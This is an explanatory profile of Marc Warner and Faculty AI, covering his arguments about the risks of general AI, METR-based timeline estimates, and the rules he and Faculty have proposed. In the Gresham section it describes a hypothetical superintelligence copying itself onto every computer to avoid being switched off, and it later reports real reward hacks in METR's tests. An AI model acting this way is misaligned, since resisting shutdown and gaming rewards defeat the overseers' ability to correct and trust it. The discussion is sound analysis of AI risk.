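# Marc Warner and Faculty AI on the risks and regulation of advanced AI

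## Who Marc Warner and Faculty are

Marc Warner is a physicist and the co-founder of Faculty, a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies. He thinks people should adopt narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, as fast as they can, but treat general AI, which would match or exceed a person at nearly everything, with great caution. In *A plea for a little more nuance in AI discourse*, a newspaper column from early 2024, he wrote that narrow AI had worked for decades in jobs such as helping radiographers to read mammograms. General AI, he wrote, called for "extreme caution" and potentially for regulation, because nobody yet understood how to build or control it.

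Warner has a commercial interest in both his call for fast AI adoption and his caution about general AI. Faculty has sold AI since 2014, and since March 2026 he has also been chief technology officer of Accenture, the consulting firm that bought Faculty. Fast adoption is good for such a business. Caution about general AI is less obviously good for it, but Faculty also earns money from AI safety work.

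### From quantum physics to applied AI

Warner has a degree in physics and a doctorate in quantum computing, which aims to build computers from objects so small that quantum mechanics governs their behaviour. According to Accenture's *Marc Warner*, his official biography, he also held a Marie Curie fellowship at Harvard, where he worked on quantum sensing. This field uses the sensitivity of quantum objects to tiny disturbances to measure very faint signals. In an older column about visas, one of several that the London business newspaper City AM lists under his name, Warner described using quantum systems to sense individual electrons.

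Warner was a physicist before he worked in AI. In *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Warner (2023) told his audience that the way computers learn from data had seemed mysterious to him too when he first studied it. Accenture credits him with fifteen years "at the frontier of AI progress". That period would have started around 2011, three years before Faculty existed, so it probably includes some of his time as a physicist. In the Gresham lecture, he compared talk of regulating AI to talk of regulating physics, which ranges from radios to nuclear weapons.

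He co-founded the company in 2014 as ASI Data Science, and it became Faculty in 2019. Faculty applies existing AI techniques to clients' problems and does not compete with the laboratories that develop the largest general models. It advises on strategy, builds and installs systems, and does safety work. It also sells a product called Frontier, which connects a client's data, AI models and business processes so that managers can make decisions from one system. At Gresham, Warner gave hospital patient flow, supply chains and the running time of machines as examples of Faculty's work. He called the design approach behind this work "human-led AI", in which every algorithm has a mechanism that governs its actions, engineers can test each component separately, and the system can give users explanations of its results.

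Faculty's best-known project is the Early Warning System it built for the National Health Service (NHS) during the COVID-19 pandemic, which helped to forecast demand for NHS services. Forecasts of rising admissions can give hospitals time to find beds and staff. The system is narrow AI in Warner's sense, a tool with one job, and hospitals still make the decisions. *Dr Marc Warner*, a short biography published by the Ditchley Foundation, credits him with helping the NHS use AI "to save thousands of lives". Warner sits on the foundation's programme committee. The foundation gives no calculation for that number, and the effect of a forecast on deaths would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else hospitals did during the pandemic.

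### Government and OpenAI

Warner sat on the AI Council, an independent committee of experts that advised the UK government, and he has belonged to the government's Digital Economy Advisory Group. Neither post gave him power to make policy, but he was advising the government on a technology while leading a company that sold it that technology.

Faculty's political connections had drawn scrutiny by 2023, as the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* mentioned. The best-known go back to the 2016 Brexit referendum, when the company worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union. Warner's brother Ben, a data scientist who worked on that campaign, later became an adviser in Boris Johnson's Downing Street while Faculty was selling its services to the state.

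Faculty was a partner of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In the same BBC interview, in June 2023, Faculty described itself as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers put ChatGPT and other OpenAI products safely into their own systems. The partnership gave Faculty a direct stake in the spread of OpenAI's models. Warner still said in the interview that governments might one day ban more powerful systems, and he also signed a public statement that AI could lead to human extinction.

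### The sale to Accenture

On 6 January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the purchase as part of the consultancy's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. (Palantir is a large American data-analysis company with many government clients.) Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March and announced that day that more than 400 Faculty staff were joining its workforce of about 784,000 (Accenture, 2026). Neither company disclosed the terms.

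On the same day, Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its Global Management Committee. He remained chief executive of Faculty, and as of December 2026 he holds both jobs. Faculty is no longer independent, though the Ditchley Foundation's biography, written before the sale, calls it the UK's leading independent AI company. Warner now speaks publicly as a senior officer of a listed multinational.

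Warner's remarks at an Accenture-sponsored Fortune event in October 2026 give some idea of what his new job involves. *'Close to zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that almost no large enterprise or government process has been rebuilt with AI at its core. He said most companies had used AI only at the edges of their work, such as in marketing and meeting notes, much as early factories used electricity only for lighting before they redesigned production around electric motors. He had come to see these transformations as "politics projects" more than technology projects. Accenture sells this kind of redesign, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But executives from Mastercard and the insurer AXA, which would be buyers of such services, also told the panel that changing the organisation was the harder part.

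### The terms Warner uses

Warner defines artificial intelligence as the field of research that tries to make computers do tasks considered intelligent when humans do them. For a long time, much of the field wrote human knowledge into programs as rules. Machine learning, the other approach, has overtaken this one because it performs better. At Gresham, Warner explained machine learning with an example about cats and dogs. Each animal is a point on a graph of weight and tooth length, and the computer guesses a line between the two groups. It checks how many animals fall on the wrong side, shifts the line a little, and repeats until the line separates the groups. The computer then classifies a new animal as a cat or a dog by which side of the line the animal falls on.

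Neural networks follow the same procedure with far more measurements and with boundaries that can bend. ChatGPT learned in a similar way. Its developers hid the last word of a sentence, had the model guess it, and adjusted the model whenever the guess was wrong, over millions of sentences. (Warner left out a later stage, in which developers train such a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.)

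In Warner's view, such a system's intelligence depends on two separate things, capability (how well it does its tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A chess computer beats every human at chess but cannot tell a cat from a dog, so it is highly capable but not at all general. Most of his terms depend on this distinction.

**Narrow AI** works only within one domain, such as playing chess, translating text or looking for cancers in medical images.

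Warner uses **artificial general intelligence (AGI)** to mean algorithms meant to be "as smart or smarter than a human" at "essentially, every task", as he told the BBC. A single system that could draft contracts, diagnose tumours and design bridges, each at least as well as a professional, would qualify.

**Superintelligence** is a system at least as general as a human being and much more capable. One example would be an AI that outdid the best lawyers, oncologists and engineers as easily as a chess computer beats a grandmaster. This definition overlaps with that of AGI, since "as smart or smarter" includes superintelligence. So when Warner warns about AGI, it is not always clear whether he means a system that equals people or one that far exceeds them, and the two may pose quite different risks.

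A second difficulty, which matters more for his practical advice, is that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, does not fit clearly on either side of his line. In the 2024 column Warner counted it as narrow AI, to be adopted with careful implementation, and added that Faculty had been installing it since 2018. A few months earlier, at Gresham, he had placed ChatGPT only somewhat below himself in generality. He also divided AI there into a green zone, which people understand and control, and a red zone, which they do not, and said that the algorithms then in production lay on a cusp between the two. These positions are hard to reconcile, because Warner advises moving quickly with narrow AI but taking care at the edge of the red zone. It is therefore unclear which advice applies to chatbots, and so to Faculty's work for OpenAI's customers.

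Three further terms describe what people can do about such systems, or how they measure them.

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Warner describes it as getting the system to care about us. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling program to shorten the waiting list, and the program removes the patients who are slowest to answer letters. This is a small failure of alignment, because the program followed the instruction without doing what the hospital wanted.

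**Compute** is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or flops, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers. They can use this count to compare models that have nothing else in common. According to Warner, the compute used to train leading models grew about a millionfold in the ten years before 2023.

**Red teaming** means asking specialists to attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In cybersecurity, for example, organisations pay outsiders to try to break into their networks. An AI red team might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, then tell the developer what worked. Faculty does this kind of work for AI developers and for government.

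### What Warner has put on record

Warner has set out his views in several forms since 2020, and they do not all carry the same weight. The earliest is *Don't leave it up to the EU*, a City AM op-ed from late February 2020 that responded to a European Union white paper published the week before. It appeared under his byline, but he wrote as "we" and presented its four principles for British regulation as Faculty's own, so it counts as a company position. Its examples are supermarket loyalty schemes, recommendation algorithms and medical software, and it does not discuss general AI.

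By the time of the BBC interview in June 2023, general AI was the main subject. The article is a reporter's account with long direct quotations, which are the safest part to rely on. The headline attributes the warning of a possible ban to a government adviser, which could suggest that Warner was speaking for the AI Council. His quoted remarks are more conditional than the headline, and in them he left the decision to governments.

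Warner's fullest statement is his Gresham lecture of 27 November 2023, and the published text is entirely his own. He spoke mostly as "I" and changed to "we" when he described Faculty's methods. Because Warner set out to explain a debate to the public, he did not endorse every proposal he described. He spent much of the hour on the arguments of pessimists and optimists without joining either camp, and told the audience that anyone who felt sure which camp was right saw the matter more clearly than he did. Two months later Faculty published a digest of the lecture, *Human-led AI* (2024), on its website and filed it under safety, which makes it difficult to separate his views from the company's.

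The Guardian interviewed Warner in 2024, and the article is again in a reporter's words apart from the quotations. His City AM column on nuance, from the same year, is in his own words. In autumn 2025 he wrote another column for the paper, *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*, in which he compared the growth of AI's abilities to the early spread of the coronavirus and called the technology's risks "poorly understood". The opinions in it are his own, but a forecast of which banking tasks AI could take over is the work of a Faculty team. He has also spoken on podcasts, but unscripted, so a stray phrase there should count for less than a sentence he wrote and revised.

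Warner's remarks at the Fortune event in October 2026 are the latest of these statements and the only ones he made as an officer of Accenture. The remarks, reported by Lichtenberg, concern how companies adopt AI and who is responsible when it fails. On responsibility, Lichtenberg quoted him as saying that most organisations should not worry "too much about the blame game right now", except in critical incidents such as a major security breach.

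## Why Warner thinks general AI could be dangerous

Warner's main fear about general AI is an accident. In the Gresham lecture he argued that a machine much more capable than people could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal that someone had given it in good faith. People are bad at stating their goals completely, and the machine would have a reason to stop them from correcting it.

### The argument of the Gresham lecture

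Warner introduced the problem with a story about a robot that fetches coffee. In the story, he asks it for a coffee as quickly as possible, and it smashes through the door on its way out. The next day he tells it to spare the door, and it steps on the cat. He forbids both, and it snatches a coffee from another customer. After he also forbids stealing, the café kitchen catches fire, and the robot makes the coffee in the flames and comes back charred. He then adds that the coffee is not that important if something physical is in the way, and the robot returns with nothing when it rains.

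A person sent out for coffee weighs the drink against the door, the cat and the fire without being told to. Warner said nobody knows how to write down all of those trade-offs, and he called this an unsolved scientific problem. Leaving some out does little harm when the task is fetching coffee, but it could do a great deal if people asked a far more powerful system to fix the climate or eliminate cancer.

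Warner then argued that such a system is possible. Because he treats capability and generality as separate dimensions, his map of intelligence has room for something as general as a person but much more capable, beyond even Einstein. He said scientists had gone wrong before by assuming that humans were special, in astronomy, biology, and quantum mechanics, where physicists once debated whether measurement needed a conscious observer. No scientific theory makes the human brain the limit of information processing, and computers already beat people at speed and some kinds of recall. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but it does not show that anyone will find out how to build one, and Warner told his audience that nobody could say for sure.

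To judge how close machines had come to human intelligence, he compared the compute used to train leading models with the computation a human brain performs in its first 18 years. He thought the newest models might have used roughly as much. But people owe much of their ability to the culture that earlier generations built, so he also gave a much higher threshold, the computation of all human brains combined. Models in 2023 were only starting to approach the lower end of that range.

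Warner warned that these estimates "could be orders of magnitude out". But if training compute kept growing a millionfold every ten years, as he said it had, a brain estimate a thousand times too low would delay the crossing by only five years. A deeper weakness of the comparison is that compute measures what goes into a model, and there is no theory for converting that into intelligence.

Warner asked his audience to picture a superintelligence as a "universal chess computer" instead of a god or a devil. A chess computer has a goal, a board that represents the world, and moves it can make. For a superintelligence, the board would be the whole world and the moves anything it could control. The question is whether people who cannot write a word processor without bugs could build such a machine without flaws.

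This picture also explains why people might not be able to switch the machine off. Suppose they ask it to reduce the carbon in the atmosphere. It might predict that people whose livelihoods depend on emissions would try to stop it, and copy itself onto every computer on the internet to prevent this. It needs no malice or survival instinct to do so, because it cannot reach its goal once it is switched off. Warner did not think the problem hopeless. He described a design in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want, and so checks with them before acting on a doubtful command. But engineers would have to build this in deliberately.

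He also quoted the heads of AI laboratories to show that the people building the technology were worried. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. That figure includes misuse and wars between states, so it is not the probability of the accident that Warner described. Warner gave no estimate of his own in the lecture.

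### The burden of proof and the extinction statement

Almost six months earlier, Warner had given the BBC a shorter argument that assumes nothing about how the machine works. He said that humans dominate the planet mainly because of their intelligence, and that "nobody in the world" could give a good scientific justification for why objects as smart as us or smarter should be safe. He concluded that there was a risk, not that such objects would be terrible. Because of that risk, he urged caution and, at the very least, strong limits on compute.

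Warner's argument puts the burden of proof on developers. An optimist could reply that nobody can prove the safety of a machine that does not exist yet, and that engineers usually learn what is safe by building things and watching them fail. That reply is fair for most technologies, but it depends on people surviving the failures and being able to correct them. The lecture's argument about the off switch is a reason to doubt that they could, which strengthens Warner's case.

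By the time of the interview, Warner had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's web page presents the statement as a way to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates the statement to 30 May 2023. Other signatories include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagree about all three could sign it. In a 2025 City AM column on exponentials, Warner promoted *Intelligence Rising*, a documentary about the risks of the race towards AGI.

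### Do the premises fit today's models?

The chess computer was a poor analogy for the ChatGPT of 2023. Programmers give a chess program its goal, but ChatGPT learned mainly by predicting words, and nobody programmed it with a goal about the world. The analogy has improved since then, because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

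A model that learns to earn rewards can learn to do so in the wrong way. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to hack. Reward hacks are a real example of the coffee robot's failure, although cheating on a software test harms nobody.

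Some researchers think the chess example is too reassuring. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another interview with Soares, discusses the "alien drives" that may emerge from training. A chess computer at least pursues the goal its programmers chose. Warner allowed for this possibility when he said a superintelligence's values might be "inputted or learned", but his coffee story covers only instructions.

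The story is also somewhat less convincing now, because today's language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text and would hardly need a rule about the cat. But they still misjudge harder requests. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. A model may also understand what people want without pursuing it.

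Warner's distinction between narrow and general AI is harder to defend, since he has classed generative AI as narrow while rating ChatGPT only somewhat less general than himself. One way to reconcile these views is to classify the job rather than the model. In an account of a panel for MIT alumni, Faculty (2023) quoted his definition of narrow AI as algorithms "trying to achieve relatively limited things in relatively limited circumstances". A language model that a bank uses only to sort complaints fits this definition, even if the same model can also write software and explain chemistry. This is a sensible way to assess the bank's project, but the model is still just as general, and a safety problem in it would affect every customer who uses it.

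Today's models are also general in a very uneven way. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A single point on Warner's map cannot represent such a model well. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to charts of this kind, arguing that there is no scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Distances on Warner's map therefore mean little. This does not undermine his risk argument, which requires only that something could rank above people.

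### The objection about present harms

Other critics think talk of AGI distracts from the dangers of existing systems, such as bias in recruitment and facial-recognition tools. Warner told the BBC that this was like asking whether you want cars or aeroplanes to be safe, and said, "I want both." Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, took much the same position in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, urging governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence while they deal with misinformation and malicious use.

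This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only one kind of harm matters, but a weaker one to the complaint about distraction, which concerns the limited time of ministers, journalists and researchers. Car safety and aeroplane safety have their own regulators and engineers, so work on one takes little time from the other, but in 2023 the same few officials and experts were dealing with both kinds of AI risk.

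Warner's reply is also an analogy, though at the MIT panel he had called it "a very bad idea" to reason about AGI by analogy. He was objecting to people who expect AGI to go well because television and the internet did. Most of his own comparisons are safer, since the chess computer and the coffee robot come with a mechanism that a listener can examine, but the comparison with cars and aeroplanes has no such mechanism.

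### How soon?

Warner has never published a date for superintelligence. At Gresham he said that other people's shortest estimates were two to five years and their longest a few decades, and that almost everyone's had shortened over the previous decade. Early in 2024, he wrote that general AI was "hopefully" some way off. By autumn 2025 he was comparing AI's progress to the coronavirus in February 2020, citing a chart from METR as evidence.

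The chart comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and then recorded how often each AI model succeeded at the same tasks. Models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model's "time horizon", h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ gives one half. The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

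Warner wrote that METR had tested how long AI takes to complete tasks compared with humans, and that "AI capabilities" had doubled every seven months. Both statements are slightly wrong. The hours in the chart are how long the tasks take humans, and AI models usually finish much faster. The doubling was in the length of the tasks that models could complete, at a success rate of only 50 per cent.

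From this trend he concluded that AI could handle month-long projects by itself in five to seven years. The trend gives an earlier date. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, and going from two hours to 167 takes about 6.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is about 45 months, which gives a date of mid-2029, while Warner's range is 2030 to 2032. He did not explain the difference, but a stricter standard of success would account for much of it. At 80 per cent reliability, Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter, which adds 14 to 18 months and brings the total to about five years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the same delay at 14 months.

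Warner gave Faculty's forecast for banking in the same column, and it was also cautious. Faculty's team thought AI could automate 15-minute tasks by 2026, four-hour tasks three years later, and work lasting several days in the early 2030s. On METR's trend, going from 15 minutes to four hours takes four doublings, or 28 months, rather than three years.

The seven-month doubling time was already an old figure. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year. In its January revision, METR kept the seven-month average since 2019 but found doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 131 days, AI would become able to do Warner's month-long projects in early 2028, and at 89 days, in spring 2027.

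Measurements in 2026 support the faster pace. On Warner's trend, the time horizon should have grown from two hours in autumn 2025 to about three by February. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR instead estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. METR's new tests had also raised some earlier scores, so not all of the jump is progress. Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of the year but soon thought her forecast was much too low. By May the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

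METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

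The trend's doubling time looks solid. In a re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that it changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, although errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) showed that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so models could progress through that range easily. Warner's calculation starts above that range, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but hardly any of METR's tasks at the time took humans close to 167 hours.

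The more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years at Warner's pace. Naam also found that the gap was growing. Warner had warned that the forecast works best for well-defined tasks with plenty of data, so his five to seven years may be too long for software tests and about right, or even too short, for messy office work. None of these estimates is for AGI, which by his definition would have to manage essentially every task.

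### The safety research Warner favours

At the MIT panel Warner said that Europe should "innovate our way to safety". At Gresham he complained that developers were mostly creating powerful algorithms that they neither controlled nor understood well, and he described two routes to safety. Developers could build more general systems step by step from safe, understandable parts, checking at each step before adding power. Or they could aim directly at the red zone of AI that nobody yet understands or controls, but with mathematical guarantees of safety.

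Faculty's human-led AI follows the first route. Its three tenets are that AI should be safe, modular and human-centric. Suppose a hospital manages patient flow with a system in which one component forecasts arrivals, another forecasts discharges, and a third suggests where to open beds. The system is safe, in Faculty's sense, if a governance mechanism controls what each algorithm may do, so that the third could suggest opening a ward but not cancel an operation. Because the system is modular, engineers can test the arrivals forecast against last winter's admissions without changing the other components. It is human-centric if it can show a bed manager that it forecasts a shortage on Thursday because flu cases are rising, so that the manager can disagree.

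Faculty's published research fits these tenets. In 2019, Faculty researchers Christopher Frye and Ilya Feige described a method called Parenting, in which an AI agent learns from human guidance to avoid dangerous behaviour. They tested it in small simulated grid worlds. Around 2020, the company's researchers published papers on Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. In the hospital example, it could show how much of Thursday's forecast came from flu and how much from the day of the week.

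This approach probably can't be applied to frontier models, the most capable general systems. Faculty can put a language model inside a modular system, restrict its actions and check its outputs. But the model itself has no separate parts that engineers designed for known purposes, because training shapes the whole network at once. Testing the model from the outside is also difficult. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

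Faculty accepted this limit in its digest of the lecture, writing that human-led AI works within the green zone and that the red zone "will require other approaches". Warner named three of these at Gresham: David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, Yoshua Bengio's Beneficial AI Roadmap, and Stuart Russell's inverse reinforcement learning, which has machines infer people's goals from their behaviour.

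Mathematical guarantees would be stronger than any test, but a proof can show only that a system meets its specification, and the coffee robot met its specification on most mornings. A guarantee would protect people only if someone had first written down what they wanted, or at least a reliable list of what the machine must never do. Such a list may be feasible for a hospital scheduler, but for a machine that can act anywhere in the world, writing one is the problem Warner called unsolved.

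## What rules Warner and Faculty have asked for

Warner and his colleagues have proposed rules for AI since early 2020. They have always wanted the rules for narrow AI to depend on what a system is for. In 2023, Warner suggested limits on compute for general AI, and perhaps a ban, but he has never said what the compute limit should be.

### Standards for each use

In February 2020, Warner responded in City AM to a European Union white paper on AI. The paper proposed strict rules for high-risk AI in sectors such as medicine, including advance vetting and human oversight, and a voluntary labelling scheme for everything else. Britain had just left the EU and had no approach of its own. Warner feared that if Britain waited, others would write the rules for its industry.

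Warner wanted regulators to set precise thresholds for each use of AI on five qualities: accuracy, fairness, privacy, robustness (whether a tool fails unexpectedly) and explainability. A supermarket loyalty scheme might have to meet the thresholds only for fairness and privacy, while an algorithm making clinical decisions would have to beat the average human on all five. Regulators would publish these standards and license each kind of system, with light checks for supermarkets and tough inspections for hospitals. They would need their own data scientists and engineers, and the power to investigate any algorithm. He did not want Parliament to turn the industry's ethical codes into law, because he thought they were so vague that they would become blanket regulation.

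Warner's proposal was closer to the EU's plan than the headline suggested, since both graded AI by the harm it could do. It was stricter in one respect, because Warner would have required a licence for the supermarket's scheme, while the EU would only have offered it a label. The thresholds work better for some qualities than others. A regulator can compare an algorithm's accuracy with that of radiologists reading the same scans, but it is harder to say what better-than-average explainability means. The method also assumes that a system has one job. Faculty was developing ways to measure these qualities, so it stood to gain from a law that required the measurements.

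Two and a half years later, Faculty asked for less. In *Our response to the UK Government's plans on AI Regulation* (2022), published eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it welcomed the government's context-specific approach and called a "lighter touch regulatory regime" right for now. It still wanted expert regulators and thought it risky to let companies judge the risks of their own AI, but it did not mention thresholds or licences. In an earlier consultation reply, *National Data Strategy* (December 2020), Faculty and the technology company Kainos asked ministers to simplify privacy law, set technical standards for sharing data and put data science on the school curriculum.

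### Compute limits and a possible ban

By June 2023 Warner was asking for a second set of rules for AGI. He told the BBC that governments could regulate narrow AI like existing technology, but that AGI needed strong transparency and audit requirements, more built-in safety technology, and strong limits on compute. He also saw a strong argument for eventually banning algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of compute, though he left that decision to governments.

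Warner did not spell out what these rules would require. He named no auditor, gave no figure for compute and did not define complexity. Transparency might mean that a developer must disclose its training data, compute and test results, and an audit might mean that an outsider checks them. Warner said the next six months to a year would call for "sensible decisions".

### The policy grid

At Gresham in November 2023, Warner did not repeat the call for compute limits and was more doubtful about regulation in general. He said that Britain regulates even housing and energy badly, and that bad rules for a technology experts do not fully understand could make the danger worse.

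Warner proposed sorting policies by how soon superintelligence will arrive and how easy it will be to make it care about us. He described policies for two of the four resulting scenarios.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence comes soon** | No policy named | Put a massive brake on the technology's spread, stop most research, create a single international research centre |
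| **Superintelligence comes late** | Encourage research and deploy AI widely | No policy named |

Each policy does harm if its supporters have guessed wrong. Slowing the technology's spread leaves a few people in control of it, and halting research deprives the world of useful applications. Countries might also learn from the international centre and then start secret programmes of their own. But if superintelligence is near and hard to align, more research makes "superweapons" more likely, and wide deployment could give everyone access to them.

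Policies for the two combinations left blank are easy to suggest. If superintelligence is far off but hard to align, governments should fund alignment research now, while there is time. If it is near but easy to align, the main danger comes from whoever controls it, so rules about ownership and access matter most.

Because nobody knows which corner we are in, Warner wanted a portfolio of policies that would protect against the worst outcomes in every corner and keep as many of the benefits as possible. He said he would present a version of one, but ended the lecture with only a general rule to move fast in the green zone and cautiously in the red. He left open whether caution meant building openly in small steps or using regulation to stop a race.

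A portfolio can't settle everything, because a government cannot stop most research and encourage it at the same time. To choose, it needs at least a rough idea of the odds. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is near and hard to align, L the loss from pressing ahead in that case, and D the cost of a needless delay in every other case. If a brake would work, it is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

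With p at 10 per cent, L has to be more than nine times D. Anyone who thinks L includes human extinction will accept that easily, so the disagreement is about p and whether a brake would work. The formula also leaves out the fact that a government can lift a pause, while nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. This is a stronger argument for caution about releasing models than for halting research.

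### Lessons from other industries

Warner thought developers of powerful AI might have to show beforehand, partly with numbers, that their systems will be safe, as companies that want to build nuclear power stations must. As a drawback, he cited critics who say regulation has kept nuclear power from spreading, so more people die from coal's air pollution than from nuclear accidents. AI developers would also find the numbers much harder to produce, because engineers know how often a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how a neural network behaves in a new situation.

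Warner proposed that a powerful algorithm should have to pass a test before release, as a drug must pass clinical trials. Critics say that the bureaucracy of trials keeps useful drugs from patients, some of whom die as a result. Posner drew the same comparison in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in software. One weakness of the comparison is that developers keep updating a model after its test and users keep connecting it to new tools, whereas a pill stays the same after its trial.

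Warner thought developers should, at least at first, offer powerful algorithms only to people they know and trust, much as banks have to check who their customers are. He added that these checks have burdened banks enormously without a matching fall in fraud. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. According to Posner, it delayed the public release and gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could fix the flaws the model found.

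Warner named no drawback for his other two examples, red teaming in cybersecurity and accident investigation in aviation, but both have one. A red team finds only the weaknesses it thinks to look for. Air crash investigators have made flying much safer by establishing what went wrong, but they start after the crash, which would be too late for the accident Warner fears most.

### What Faculty told policymakers

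Faculty's most specific proposals on advanced AI came from its chief commercial officer, John Gibson. He set them out in a speech at the Royal Society on 28 February 2024, during the Foundation for Science and Technology's debate *Can Artificial Intelligence be regulated and if so how?*. Faculty published the speech as *Artificial Intelligence: can it be regulated?*, which is misdated to 2019 on its website.

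Gibson was content for existing regulators to oversee ordinary businesses that use narrow AI, but he worried more about criminals. Developers first train a model that will answer any question, then add safety training so that it refuses dangerous ones. Someone who stole the earlier version could get its help with anything. EU law required secure storage only for models classed as a systemic risk, and Gibson wanted a lower threshold that included some less powerful ones. He thought governments might eventually restrict access to AGI as they restrict the ingredients of weapons. He also wanted a law requiring developers of large models to fund safety research in proportion to what they spend building them. This would put money into the problem that Warner calls unsolved, and it could also bring business to Faculty, which sells safety work.

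Gibson's one exception to his relaxed view of narrow AI was autonomous weapons, which he called "a scary technology" that was not getting the debate it needed. He proposed no rule for them. The day before, Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, had told MPs in the Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) that AI could automate human-like work on weapons systems as well as in the back office. He said about a quarter of Faculty's work was in defence. He mostly advised the MPs on how the Ministry of Defence buys software.

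Another Faculty director, Tom Nixon, gave oral evidence to the all-party parliamentary group on AI in March 2023. The evidence was for Big Innovation Centre's brief on consumer data, *Big Brother or Big Benefit?* (2023). Faculty does not appear to have sent written evidence to any parliamentary inquiry under its present or former name.

### Would a compute limit work?

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before training starts, because it is roughly

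C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both raises that to 2.4 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would apply only to the larger model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also used compute. It imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more compute than any previous model, as Lawfare noted at the time.

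Developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, which weakens a fixed limit. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could stay just under the limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much. To hold ability constant, the government would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level, and each cut would affect more and smaller developers. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model calculate for longer on each question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

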